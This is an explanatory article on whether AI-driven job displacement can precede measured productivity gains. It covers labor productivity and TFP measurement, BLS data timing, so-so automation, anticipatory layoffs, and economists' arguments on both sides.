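# Could AI Displace Workers Before Productivity Statistics Show a Gain?

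## What displacement and measured productivity mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) can displace workers by taking over tasks they were paid to do, so that employers need fewer of them. It can also raise productivity, which is the amount an economy produces per unit of input, such as labor or equipment. The same software may do both, but not necessarily at the same time, and government statisticians track the two with different surveys on different schedules.

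Whether job losses or productivity gains come first matters because somebody has to bear the cost of lost work. Higher productivity means more income from the same amount of labor and capital. People receive that income as wages, profits or lower prices, and governments can tax it to fund unemployment benefits or retraining. If the gains arrive after the job losses, the cost falls on savings, families and existing public budgets in the meantime. If the gains have arrived but don't yet show in official figures, budget offices and central banks may act as though the extra income doesn't exist, because they plan on the recorded numbers. A "measured gain" is a productivity increase that appears in official statistics, regardless of what happened earlier inside firms.

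### Labor productivity and total factor productivity

Labor productivity, which news reports usually just call "productivity", is real output divided by hours worked. "Real" means adjusted for price changes. In the United States, the hours include those of employees, the self-employed and unpaid family workers, according to *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' methods handbook. Hours worked include coffee breaks and machine downtime but not paid vacation.

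Output per hour can rise for many reasons. *Productivity Measures*, an older handbook chapter from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, lists new technology, better skills, better management, economies of scale and greater use of equipment, energy and purchased services. A company that doubles its machines per employee will probably produce more per hour of work, but it has also paid for the machines.

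Total factor productivity (TFP) allows for that expense. It is the part of output growth left over after growth in labor and capital. The economist Robert Solow showed in the 1950s how to calculate it, and the method, growth accounting, comes down to one line:

output growth = (capital share × capital growth) + (labor share × labor growth) + TFP growth

The shares are the portions of total cost that go to capital and to workers. The Bureau uses them as weights because nobody can directly observe how much output one more machine or one more hour of work yields. If markets are perfectly competitive and doubling every input exactly doubles output, each input's share of cost equals its effect on output. The Bureau assumes both conditions hold, so its TFP figures are only as reliable as those assumptions.

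Suppose that capital and labor each receive half of output, which is close to the American split. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put labor's share at 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose also that in one year output grows by 3 percent, capital by 4 percent and hours by 1 percent. Capital then accounts for 2 points of the growth in output and labor for half a point, which leaves TFP growth of 0.5 percent. Labor productivity grows by about 2 percent, the growth in output less the growth in hours, and three quarters of that comes from workers having more capital to work with.

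Suppose instead that firms increase their capital by 1 percent, buying software and servers that replace 1 percent of hours worked, and output stays the same. Labor productivity rises by about 1 percent, but TFP growth is zero because the half point saved on labor equals the half point added in capital. The headline statistic, labor productivity, has risen and people have lost work, yet there is no additional output from which to compensate them. A claim about whether displacement came before productivity gains can therefore be true for one measure and false for the other.

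When the Bureau calculates TFP for a single industry, it also counts energy, materials and purchased services as inputs, and purchased services would ordinarily include a subscription to an AI model. An insurer that replaces claims handlers with such a subscription raises its output per hour at once, but its TFP improves only if the new arrangement uses fewer inputs in total. The Bureau also sorts workers in each industry into 192 groups by age, sex, education and whether they are self-employed, and weights each group's hours by its wages. If firms stopped hiring recent graduates, the remaining hours would come from workers who were, on average, older and better paid. Output per hour would tend to rise, but the Bureau would attribute part of the rise to the change in the workforce and exclude that part from TFP.

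TFP is a residual, so it also includes any errors in the accounts. Economists have long used it as a stand-in for technical progress, but it also reflects economies of scale, better management and the movement of resources between firms. It is also sensitive to spending on training and new processes that national accounts do not treat as investment.

### How the United States compiles the figures

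The Bureau of Economic Analysis, part of the Commerce Department, estimates the output used in the main business-sector productivity figure. It starts from gross domestic product (GDP) and subtracts what government, households and nonprofit institutions serving households produce. Statisticians estimate output in those sectors largely from what the workers earn, so measured productivity there would grow little whatever happened. Because government is excluded, a tax office could do the same work with half its clerks without changing the business-sector figure.

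The Bureau of Labor Statistics, part of the Labor Department, estimates hours and divides output by them. Its main source for hours is the Current Employment Statistics, a monthly survey of employers that collects the hours they pay for. The bureau says it uses a second survey to remove paid leave. It takes the unpaid extra hours of salaried staff and the hours of the self-employed from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households.

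A single quarter of labor productivity data is poor evidence for or against an effect of AI, because revisions can be large relative to ordinary growth of around 2 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a preliminary estimate within 40 days of the end of each quarter, revises it about 30 days later, and revises it again about 60 days after that. Annual updates to the output data then revise the previous five years, and occasional comprehensive updates go back ten years or more. About 80 percent of the time, the second revision leaves quarterly growth between 1.0 percentage point below and 1.3 points above the preliminary figure. These are annual rates, meaning the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. For the third quarter of 2026, the first revision raised growth from 3.6 to 4.9 percent.

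TFP is published only once a year, with a long delay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* for 2025 appeared on November 20, 2026, almost eleven months after the year ended.

Employment figures, by contrast, are published monthly. If AI removed jobs and raised output in the same week, the public would probably hear about the job losses first, labor productivity some weeks later, and TFP perhaps a year after that. Anyone who argues that the losses came first has to show that the events happened in that order, because the publication schedule alone would give the same impression.

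Neither measure identifies a cause. The Bureau reported that output grew strongly in the third quarter of 2026 while hours did not change, and the Reuters report *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) suggested that the surge in productivity could explain sluggish job gains. That is possible, but productivity is output divided by hours, so weak hiring for any reason will raise it as long as output holds up. Separating AI from the other reasons requires evidence from firms and occupations.

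### Forms of displacement

AI displaces workers when it reduces the work available to people by doing some of it. The official US definition of a displaced worker is not specific to AI. It covers people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their employer closed or moved, because there was too little work for them, or because the employer abolished their position or shift. It excludes people who were never hired, even if AI is the reason.

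American statistics record layoffs better than other forms of displacement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* (JOLTS) counts layoffs and discharges together, including firings for misconduct and the end of seasonal jobs. It counts contractors under the company that formally employs them, so a bank that replaces an outside call center with a chatbot reports no layoffs from the change. The call center company reports them, if it is in the United States and cannot find other work for its staff.

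The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), which reports a household survey run every two years, found that 7.4 million people were displaced under the official definition between 2023 and 2025, up from 6.3 million between 2021 and 2023. Of the 3.3 million who had held their jobs for at least three years, 44.4 percent lost them because the employer abolished the position or shift. None of the official reasons mentions technology, so most people whose work went to software would presumably choose this one, along with everyone caught in an ordinary reorganization. The survey is also slow. A worker laid off in January 2024, just after the period the previous survey covered, did not appear in the published figures until August 2026.

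Employers can also shrink a workforce by leaving vacancies unfilled. JOLTS counts a job opening only if a specific position exists, work could start within 30 days and the employer is actively recruiting from outside. If an employer decides that software can do the job and takes down the advertisement, the opening drops out of the count, just as it would if someone had been hired. Comparing openings with hires gives some idea of which happened. JOLTS records a resignation as a quit and a retirement as an "other separation", so a company that leaves the resulting vacancy unfilled reduces its staff without a layoff.

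Displacement is hardest to see when a company simply hires fewer people, as when a growing company that would have taken on ten junior analysts takes on four. Nobody has lost a job, and there may never have been a vacancy for the other six. Low hiring in JOLTS is one sign of this. The household survey can provide another, because it separates unemployed people who lost a job from "new entrants", who are looking for work and have never worked before, as the Illinois Department of Employment Security's *Glossary of Labor Force Terms Used in the Current Population Survey* explains. A graduate who stays on at university instead and does not look for work is in neither group. No agency can count jobs that would have existed, so researchers estimate the shortfall by ranking occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do or is already being used for, and checking whether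 hiring has fallen further where exposure is high.

Some people who lose their jobs find new work, but on worse terms. Headcounts miss this because the person is employed before and after, and total hours in the economy may not fall either. In the biennial survey, about 49 percent of long-tenured workers who had lost a full-time job and were back in full-time work by January 2026 earned at least as much as before, compared with about 62 percent two years earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Characteristics (CPS)* also describes people who are "part time for economic reasons", meaning that they want full-time work but are working fewer than 35 hours a week. Any weakening of the labor market can affect both figures, so a change in them is at most consistent with displacement by AI.

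### General purpose technologies and Solow's remark

Economists have faced a version of this puzzle before. A general purpose technology spreads across the whole economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity and computing are the standard examples, and many expect AI to join them. Such technologies eventually change a great deal, but the statistics can be slow to show it. Solow, who had worked out how to calculate TFP, wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* of July 12, 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Reed College's *Case of the Day*).

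The remark became known as the Solow paradox. Triplett (1999) reviewed seven explanations for it in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*. Some concerned measurement, because banks and insurers were heavy users of computers and statisticians had no firm idea of how to define their output. Others were that computers made up only a small part of the country's capital, that the gains would come after a long delay, as they had with electricity, or that computers were less productive than people thought.

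Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson revived the paradox for AI. They argued that high hopes for a technology and disappointing productivity figures can both be justified, because the hopes concern the future and the figures describe the past, and that we should expect to see both while an economy reorganizes. Solow's remark was about output, though, not employment. Economists give three main answers to whether workers can lose out during the delay. Some hold that job losses can come first, with the measured gain following years later or not at all. Others hold that the two must appear together, because AI cannot replace many workers without raising output per hour. Still others expect job losses to come late or stay small, even if AI proves very productive.

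## The case that job losses can come first

Employers can cut jobs without the economy gaining much. AI software may cost only slightly less than the workers it replaces. Managers may also cut staff because they expect AI to do the work later, or break up an old process before the new one runs properly. Each of these can happen without the others. Software that is only slightly cheaper mainly means weak growth in total factor productivity (TFP), while premature cuts and difficult reorganizations can hold down labor productivity too.

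### So-so automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe production as a set of tasks done by either people or capital (machines and software). Automation moves a task from people to capital. Employers then immediately need fewer people for the same output, which is called the displacement effect. The productivity effect offsets this by increasing demand for workers. Automation lowers costs, so firms sell more at lower prices or their customers have money left to spend elsewhere. Either way, demand rises for workers in the tasks people still do. New kinds of work can also appear, which they call the reinstatement effect.

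The model does not require these effects to be equal in size. Using American industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded that employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement had sped up, reinstatement had weakened and productivity had grown more slowly. In that period, faster displacement coincided with slower productivity growth. However, they inferred displacement from industry accounts and did not observe machines taking over particular jobs, so their estimate may include the effects of other changes in those industries.

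Take a firm with 100 workers, each paid 1, who make 100 units. An AI service can do the work of ten of them for 9.5. The firm's total cost falls from 100 to 99.5, or 0.5 percent, while it needs 10 percent fewer workers. If prices reflect the resources used, TFP rises by about 0.5 percent as well, because the same output now takes that much less input. Had the service cost only 2, total cost would have fallen by 8 percent, and the firm would still have needed ten fewer workers. The direct loss of jobs depends on how many tasks the software takes over. The gain in TFP depends on that number multiplied by the saving on each task. Acemoglu and Restrepo's term for automation with a small saving is "so-so". (Output per worker behaves differently from TFP here, and the opposing view starts from that.)

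The size of the saving also determines how many workers the firm rehires. Suppose it passes the whole saving on to its customers, and they keep spending the same total on its product. If the service costs 9.5, the firm sells about half a percent more and rehires less than half a worker. If the service costs 2, it sells almost 9 percent more and rehires nearly eight of the ten. A technology that saves more can therefore eliminate fewer jobs.

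Competition is one reason a firm might rebuild a department to save half a percent of its costs. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), an analysis of coordination failures in labor markets, argues that firms may be unable to pass up even small efficiencies once their competitors adopt them. For a company with a profit margin of 2 percent, half a percent of costs is about a quarter of its profit. The saving must still cover the cost of installing the tool, as the paper concedes, and in many projects a saving this small would not.

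A more serious objection is that 9.5 is the price the customer pays, not what the service costs to provide. If the AI company spends 2 on computing and keeps 7.5 as profit, the economy has freed up far more resources than the customer's accounts show, and the gain has gone to the AI company's shareholders. So-so automation in the full sense requires the service to be expensive to provide, for instance because it takes a lot of computing power or because people have to check its work.

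The opposite problem arises when the replaced workers earned more than they could elsewhere. Suppose the ten workers could produce only 8 in their next jobs. The firm saves 0.5 by replacing them, but the economy uses 9.5 of resources to free labor worth 8, a loss of 1.5. Acemoglu and Restrepo have argued in later work that employers may be especially likely to automate such well-paid tasks, since they save the most there.

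Even a service that really costs 9.5 to provide may become cheaper. If its cost halves a year later, the firm's total cost falls by nearly another 5 percent, and the firm need not cut more jobs. The ten workers lose their jobs in the first year, and most of the productivity gain arrives in the second. This is probably the simplest way for job losses to come before gains, since it doesn't require managers to make a mistake or statistics to be wrong. It does require firms to switch as soon as the service becomes slightly cheaper than their staff. If they wait for a large saving, the job losses and the gain come together.

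### Acemoglu's formula and the replies to it

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the task model to the American economy as a whole. The forecast dates from April 2024, when the paper first circulated. It relies on Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting which says that a small saving in one activity raises economy-wide TFP by the size of the saving times that activity's share of GDP. Applied to AI, it becomes:

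TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, splits each of these terms into two factors. Tasks that AI could affect make up 20 percent of GDP, and firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those within ten years, so the share of tasks affected is 4.6 percent. AI saves 27 percent of the labor cost of such a task, and labor accounts for 53.5 percent of its value, so the average cost saving is about 14.4 percent. Multiplying the two results gives a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over the whole decade.

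The April 2024 working paper put the gain at 0.71 percent, which Acemoglu reduced to at most 0.55 percent to allow for tasks that are hard for AI to learn because the right decision depends on context and success has no clear measure. These figures are easy to misread as annual gains. In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that 0.71 percentage points would be a plausible gain, but noted that Acemoglu meant 0.71 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 a year.

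Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, also writing in 2024, put different numbers into much the same formula and got ten times Acemoglu's figure. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, models three scenarios through 2030 without assigning them probabilities.

| | Tasks AI could affect | Share of those where firms use it | Saving per task | Labor share | TFP gain |
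|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.7% in six years |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 60% | 3.1% in six years |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 60% | 13.4% in six years |

The savings in the last three rows are in logarithms, so 0.80 means the cost of a task falls by about 55 percent. Most of the disagreement is about how many tasks AI will affect. Aghion and Bunel's saving per task is only one and a half times Acemoglu's, but their share of tasks affected is more than six times as large.

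*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applied Acemoglu's framework to gains measured in experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and estimated productivity growth of about 20 percent over a decade. That estimate assumes that the recent improvement in models continues for several years, until the average boost reaches 175 percent per task. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, so it is less reliable for a boost that large. Acemoglu also objects that most studies of AI and productivity cover easy, well-defined tasks, which are not typical of the economy.

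*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that the estimate leaves out the most important channels, above all research. It argues that productivity growth could double if AI made research and development more capital-intensive. Korinek and colleagues included research in their model and found that it added well under 1 percent to labor productivity by 2030 in every scenario, because physical work such as running experiments holds research back. They call this a likely lower bound because they left out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up.

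Acemoglu's number is low mostly because AI affects so few tasks, not because the 27 percent saving on labor is especially small. Having so few affected tasks also limits displacement. Even if software took over all of the affected work, that would be less than 5 percent of tasks by value, so the low number is not evidence of heavy job losses with little gain. So-so automation causes large losses only if AI spreads widely while saving little on each task. If AI were used for 30 percent of tasks, as in the extreme scenario, but saved only 5 percent per task, the formula would give a TFP gain of 0.9 percent. None of the published forecasts in the table assumes that combination. They generally pair wide use with large savings, so their output gains are large too. In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches nearly 12 percent by 2030, but GDP is 32 percent larger than it would be without AI,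 according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

Acemoglu does not claim that so-so displacement is already widespread. In August 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that there was little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding, and that employment in customer service had barely moved in recent years. Customer service is the first place one would look for software that is slightly cheaper than people, so this counts against the mechanism so far. In a June interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, he still put the ten-year TFP gain at roughly 0.55 percent. By October he conceded that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, had come sooner than he expected when he made the forecast, but he maintained that companies were slow to use them in production. The 0.55 percent figure is best read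 as a forecast from early 2024, based on the evidence available then.

### Cuts made before the tool works

Employers make anticipatory cuts when they reduce staff or hiring because they expect AI to do work that it cannot yet do, unlike so-so automation, which already does the work.

The most defensible version of this case concerns trainees. Suppose a new recruit costs a firm $30,000 more than their work is worth in the first year and $15,000 less than it is worth in each later year. If the job lasts five years, the firm comes out $30,000 ahead. If managers think AI will take over the job after two years, they expect to lose $15,000, so they don't hire. They may decide this before the software exists, and their forecast may be wrong. Because new trainees produce little, not hiring them reduces the firm's output only slightly at first and may even raise its output per hour a little, although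 AI has contributed nothing.

Dismissing experienced people is harder to justify, but investors can make it attractive. They see the payroll savings within a quarter or two, while customers may take longer to leave over worse service. Outsiders also have few ways to check whether a company's AI tools work, so a chief executive who wants to appear ahead of competitors in using AI can point to a smaller workforce as proof. When the payments company Block cut almost half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. It is hard for outsiders to tell from such a statement whether AI already does the work or the company is betting that it soon will.

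Companies may also cut jobs to pay for AI. A company that has committed to buying AI services or building data centers has to find the cash, and it can usually cut payroll faster than it can get out of a lease. Strictly speaking, these layoffs count as displacement only if AI later takes over the work, but they look the same to the workers and in the layoff statistics.

Rivals add to the pressure. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, modeled an industry in which competing firms automate more than serves them jointly. Each firm chooses what share of its workers to replace. Replacing a worker saves the firm an amount *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI, but every further task is harder to integrate than the last. Workers who lose their jobs also buy less, and for each of them the industry as a whole loses sales of *ℓ*:

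*ℓ* = share of income spent on the industry's product × share of lost pay that nothing replaces × wage

With *N* firms of equal size, a firm that cuts a job keeps the full saving *s* but loses only *ℓ*/*N* in sales. It does best by replacing a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its workers, where *k* measures how quickly integration gets harder. If the firms could commit to acting together, they would replace only (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

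Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with AI that costs 30 percent of the wage, workers who spend half their income on the industry's product, and new jobs or benefits that replace 30 percent of lost pay. With a wage of 1, *s* is 0.7 and *ℓ* is 0.35. If *k* is 1 and there are ten firms, each firm replaces 66.5 percent of its workers, although all the firms would earn the most if they stopped at 35 percent. Automation adds about 1.2 percent of the original wage bill to each firm's profit, compared with 6.1 percent if they had all stopped at 35 percent. No firm gains by replacing fewer workers on its own, whatever the others do. A monopolist would not over-automate because it would bear the entire loss of sales.

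This explains why firms might automate too much, but not why they would do so too early. The AI in the model works from the first day. In the basic version, each firm's output also stays the same, so output per worker rises as soon as people leave. A model of premature cuts would need managers who overrate the tool or gain from moving first. The share of income that workers are assumed to spend on their industry's products is also high for a single industry, since insurance clerks do not spend half their income on insurance. The assumption suits an entire economy better, but there the owners' spending matters too, and the basic version sets that to zero. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend in an extension and still find too much automation. Korinek and colleagues state that their scenarios leave out the link between lost jobs and weaker demand.

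The obvious objection to anticipatory cuts is that they hurt the firm that makes them. If the firm with 100 workers dismisses ten and the AI does none of their work, output drops to 90. The firm saves ten workers' wages but loses 10 units of sales, which were worth more than those wages if the business was profitable. It will have to hire again, perhaps at higher pay, and train the new people. Employer surveys, discussed later, provide some evidence of how often this happens.

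The objection limits how long such cuts can last, but it does not rule them out. Output per worker in this example is the same before and after, so people have lost work with no gain in labor productivity. Managers may also take a while to notice the problem, because the remaining staff can hide it by working longer hours. Ninety people working 44 hours a week do about as much as a hundred working 40. Total hours hardly change, and neither does output per hour if the staff report their hours accurately. Rehiring may not help the people who left, since the firm can fill the posts with contractors or in another country. A firm that skipped two years of graduate recruitment may also never hire the graduates it passed over.

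### Reorganizing around AI

A tool can work well in a demonstration and still take years to fit into a business. Suppose the firm that replaces ten workers with a service costing 9.5 also has to spend 3 in the first year on tidying its records, rewriting procedures and correcting the software's errors. Its total cost that year rises from 100 to 102.5, so its TFP falls even though it has cut ten jobs. The service saves 0.5 a year, so the firm needs six years to recover the 3. If the service cost only 2, the firm would come out ahead in the first year despite the same expense. Reorganization therefore delays the gain most where the automation is so-so. The productivity J-curve starts from the observation that national accounts leave much of this spending out of investment.

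A cautious firm would avoid the problem by keeping its staff until the new process was shown to work. The costs of reorganization would then come first, and the job losses would come later, at the same time as the gain. Many firms presumably do this, but it means paying for the work twice, at 109.5 in the example, and employees who know that their jobs will end tend to leave early. Reorganization also requires labor. If the firm spends the 3 on keeping three of the ten workers for a year to check the software's output, it loses seven people in the first year instead of ten.

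The difficulty grows if many firms attempt this at once. In *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, Acemoglu and Restrepo name two things that slow an economy's adjustment to automation and weaken the gains from it: a mismatch between workers' skills and what the new technology requires, and automation that proceeds too fast, possibly at the expense of other ways to raise productivity. A shortage of people who can run the new processes holds back output per hour in the firms that have adopted them. Unemployment among the people those firms let go reduces GDP but does not in itself lower output per hour.

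## The case that job losses and productivity gains must appear together

If a country produces as much as before in fewer hours of work, its labor productivity, or output per hour, rises at once. Suppose output stays the same and employers cut a share *d* of all hours worked. Then:

rise in output per hour = *d* / (1 − *d*)

If output stays the same, cutting hours worked by 1 percent raises output per hour by about 1 percent, and cutting them by 10 percent raises it by about 11 percent. Economists who rely on this arithmetic conclude that AI cannot have put large numbers of people out of work in a country where labor productivity has barely moved.

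### Economists who make the argument

The American economist Dean Baker has argued for years that job losses and productivity gains must appear together. In Angry Bear's *A1 and Productivity Growth* (2023), he took up a well-known estimate that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. He calculated that if AI eliminated all of them over 20 years while GDP stayed constant, productivity would grow by roughly 3 percent a year. When the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee predicted mass displacement, Baker replied that it "has another name", productivity growth. In *The GOP Wants to Put Workers Under AI's Thumb*, he noted that the Congressional Budget Office expects productivity to grow by only 1.5 percent a year over the next decade, and concluded that its forecast does not include mass unemployment from AI.

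The consultancy Oxford Economics used the same reasoning to test whether AI had already displaced workers. "If AI were already replacing labour at scale, productivity growth should be accelerating," it wrote in *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (January 2026). Generally it wasn't, and ITPro quoted the firm's finding that growth in other major advanced economies was also "largely unexceptional". Oxford Economics concluded that companies were not replacing workers with AI on a significant scale, though it thought this could change quickly.

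*AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the firm also acknowledged that productivity gains from new technologies often take years. The argument survives this concession because doing the same work in fewer hours raises productivity immediately, even though better products and better-run companies can take years. A greater limitation is that the test applies only to job losses "at scale". Employers blamed AI for nearly 55,000 American job cuts in the first eleven months of 2025. In an economy with roughly 160 million jobs, losing that many would raise output per worker by about 0.03 percent, which is too little to detect.

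A month later, Erik Brynjolfsson applied the arithmetic in the other direction, inferring a productivity gain from employment and output figures. In a *Financial Times* article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026), he noted that statisticians had revised American payroll growth down by about 403,000 jobs while GDP remained strong. He put 2025 productivity growth at roughly 2.7 percent, nearly double the earlier average. Fortune (2026) reported a similar argument from Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, who took rising output and falling employment in information and communication technology to imply a large contribution from AI.

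That step does not follow from the arithmetic. Replacing workers without losing output raises output per hour, but output per hour can also rise without new technology. Philip Luck pointed out in CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that this happens when companies let go of staff they had kept on through a slump, and he cited the productivity spikes after the recessions of 2001 and 2009. Brown himself attributed the sector's earlier job cuts to overhiring during the pandemic.

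A fall in hours also does not have to mean unemployment. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Fortune (2026), treated 40 percent unemployment and a three-day week as the same thing, since both remove two fifths of the hours. Hours may not fall at all, because when higher productivity lowers costs and prices, firms sell more and need workers to make the extra output. Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago notes that employment may then rise or fall, depending on whether the extra sales outweigh the saving in labor. So although large job losses imply a rise in output per hour, such a rise can also happen without job losses.

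### Summers and the problem of delay

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, raised the same difficulty about computers and robots a decade earlier. Summers (2015) said that productivity should have been surging whether technology was helping workers or replacing them, but it was dismal. He argued that anyone who believed the effects of technology come with a long lag could not also believe that it had already disrupted employment.

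Equitable Growth's *The future of work in the second machine age* reported that he also expected the transition to create jobs for a while, because somebody has to install the new systems. If installation took more labor than the system later saved in a year, employment would rise before it fell. If the firm kept three of its ten replaced workers for a year to check the software, it would make the same output with 93 people, so its output per worker would already be 7.5 percent higher. In this case, reorganization reduces both the productivity gain and the job losses in the first year.

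Summers did not think he had solved the puzzle, but in Bruegel's *The puzzle of technical dis-employment and productivity slowdown* (2015), a review of the debate, he suggested that statisticians might be missing a growing share of output as the economy moved toward services, whose quality is hard to measure. Adam Posen, an economist also in the review, trusted the employment figures more than GDP because statisticians count workers directly but have to construct much of GDP. John Fernald, however, put the effect of mismeasurement at one or two tenths of a percentage point, while labor productivity growth had slowed by about two points. Errors of that size could hide the effect of modest job losses, but to hide mass displacement they would have to be many times larger and to have grown just as the jobs disappeared.

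### What happens to the ten workers

The firm in the earlier example had 100 workers, each paid 1, who made 100 units. It replaced ten of them with an AI service costing 9.5, which made the automation only "so-so". These numbers and the arithmetic that follows are invented for illustration.

The firm still makes 100 units, so units per worker rise by 11 percent. But it now buys part of that output from another company. Its value added, which is output minus purchases from other companies, falls to 90.5. With 90 workers, value added per worker rises by only 0.6 percent. The firm's productivity gain is therefore either large or almost zero, depending on which measure of output one uses.

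GDP is the sum of value added across a country, so the national result depends on who supplies the AI and what the ten workers do next. The table assumes that the economy consists only of the firm, its supplier and the ten workers, and that the supplier employs nobody.

| AI supplier | The ten displaced workers | National output | People working | Change in output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
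| Domestic | Stay jobless | 100 | 90 | +11% |
| Domestic | Produce half as much as before | 105 | 100 | +5% |
| Domestic | Do work that adds nothing to GDP | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Foreign | Stay jobless | 90.5 | 90 | +0.6% |
| Foreign | Produce half as much as before | 95.5 | 100 | −4.5% |

Baker and Oxford Economics have something like the first row in mind, and the argument works in that case. If the supplier employed two people, the gain would still be large, at 8.7 percent. Yet the country is no richer, because it still produces 100. The ten workers have lost 10 in wages, of which 9.5 goes to the AI supplier and 0.5 to the firm or its customers.

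The rise in average output per worker also gives the firm no reason to hire. Acemoğlu and Johnson (2023), in *Rebalancing AI*, stress that firms base hiring on what one more worker would add, not on the average, and that automation can raise the average without raising what one more worker adds. Here another worker would still add 1 unit for a wage of 1, while the software produces that unit for 0.95.

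Total factor productivity (TFP) rises by only about 0.5 percent in the first row, if the service really costs 9.5 to provide, because the economy has mostly swapped labor for capital. Labor productivity is therefore the better measure for detecting replacement, and economists at the Economic Policy Institute (EPI) prefer it for discussing technology and jobs for the same reason. Word processors and checkout scanners changed how people work, but in the accounts they count as extra capital per worker, which TFP leaves out.

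Labor productivity and total factor productivity (TFP) can grow at very different rates. Luck reported that American labor productivity grew by roughly 2.5 percent over the four quarters to early 2026, while TFP adjusted for how hard firms work their existing staff and equipment grew by 0.07 percent. He attributes the gap to the labor market's adjustment after the pandemic, not to AI.

### Imported AI

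If a foreign company provides the service, the 9.5 doesn't count toward the country's GDP. If the ten workers remain jobless, output per worker rises by 0.6 percent even though total output falls by 9.5 percent. If they find jobs at half their former output, output per worker falls by 4.5 percent. Each would have to produce 0.95, almost as much as before, to return output per worker to its original level.

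This matters less for the United States, where several of the leading AI developers are based, than for countries whose companies buy from them. A call center in Manila or an insurer in Lyon could save money by replacing staff with an American model, but most of the value added would move to the United States. The example also assumes that the money doesn't return as orders for the country's exports. If it did, the ten workers might find better work.

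### Displaced workers who take worse jobs

In 2017, when economists were asking why robots did not show up in the productivity figures, the journalist Ryan Avent replied to the argument from arithmetic in *How Low-Paying Jobs and Weak Safety Nets Reduce Innovation and Productivity*. He argued that displaced workers still have bills to pay and must look for other jobs. If a robot unveiled tomorrow could do the work of 30 percent of the workforce, employment would therefore not fall by 30 percent. Instead, in his account, wages would fall until it became worthwhile to hire people for work of very little value, such as being the fifth landscaper at a technology magnate's house. High employment, weak wages and weak productivity growth could then accompany rapid automation.

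The economist Noah Smith tested part of this story in Noahpinion's *Robuts takin' jerbs* (2017), using a model by Paul Krugman. In the model, firms can make the same good with either a machine-heavy technique or a labor-heavy one. When only the machine-heavy technique improves, wages fall and workers move into labor-heavy production, much as Avent described, but productivity growth across the economy still speeds up. To make it slow down, Smith also had to assume that the labor-heavy technique had stopped improving, which would mean the slowdown came from too little technological progress rather than too much.

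The example is consistent with Smith's argument if the AI is domestic. The firm and its software still make the 100, and whatever the ten people produce in their new jobs adds to that, so output per worker cannot fall below its starting point, though it can stay very close to it. Avent also argued that cheap labor discourages other employers from investing in labor-saving equipment, which would hold back growth elsewhere and could cancel a small gain.

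The third row of the table, where the gain disappears, is more realistic than it looks. Turner (2017), in *Is productivity growth becoming irrelevant?*, described how much skilled labor goes into contests over existing income. Hiring more commercial lawyers does not raise measured output, because companies' legal bills count as a cost of producing something else. If the ten displaced workers joined the legal departments of companies suing one another, everyone would be employed and GDP would still be 100. In a different version, half of a country's farmers become unnecessary and find work as criminals and police. Nobody is better off, but measured productivity rises because statisticians conventionally value public services at what they cost.

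Avent's case is probably the most serious gap in the argument, because most people who lose a job eventually take another. It also means that the signs to look for depend on a country's safety net. A country with a strong safety net might see unemployment and a clear rise in output per hour, while a country with a weak one might see displaced workers' pay fall and little change in unemployment or output per hour.

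### When output falls as well

The arithmetic also works only if output holds up. When firms cut jobs in anticipation of AI, output may fall too, and output per worker can then stay the same. Oxford Economics' test would show no sign of displacement, even though people had lost their jobs because of AI, or at least because of what their managers believed about it.

Output might fall even if the software works, because people without wages buy less. A reader of Noahpinion argued to Smith that if demand falls as fast as firms automate, output per worker never rises. Smith answered that firms that can produce more with less must cut their inputs by more than their output. In the example, a firm that could sell only 90 units would need 81 workers to make them, and output per worker would still rise by 11 percent. The reader replied that employers might not cut that many jobs. They may be tired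 of layoffs or expect sales to recover. If the firm kept all 90 workers, the gain would disappear.

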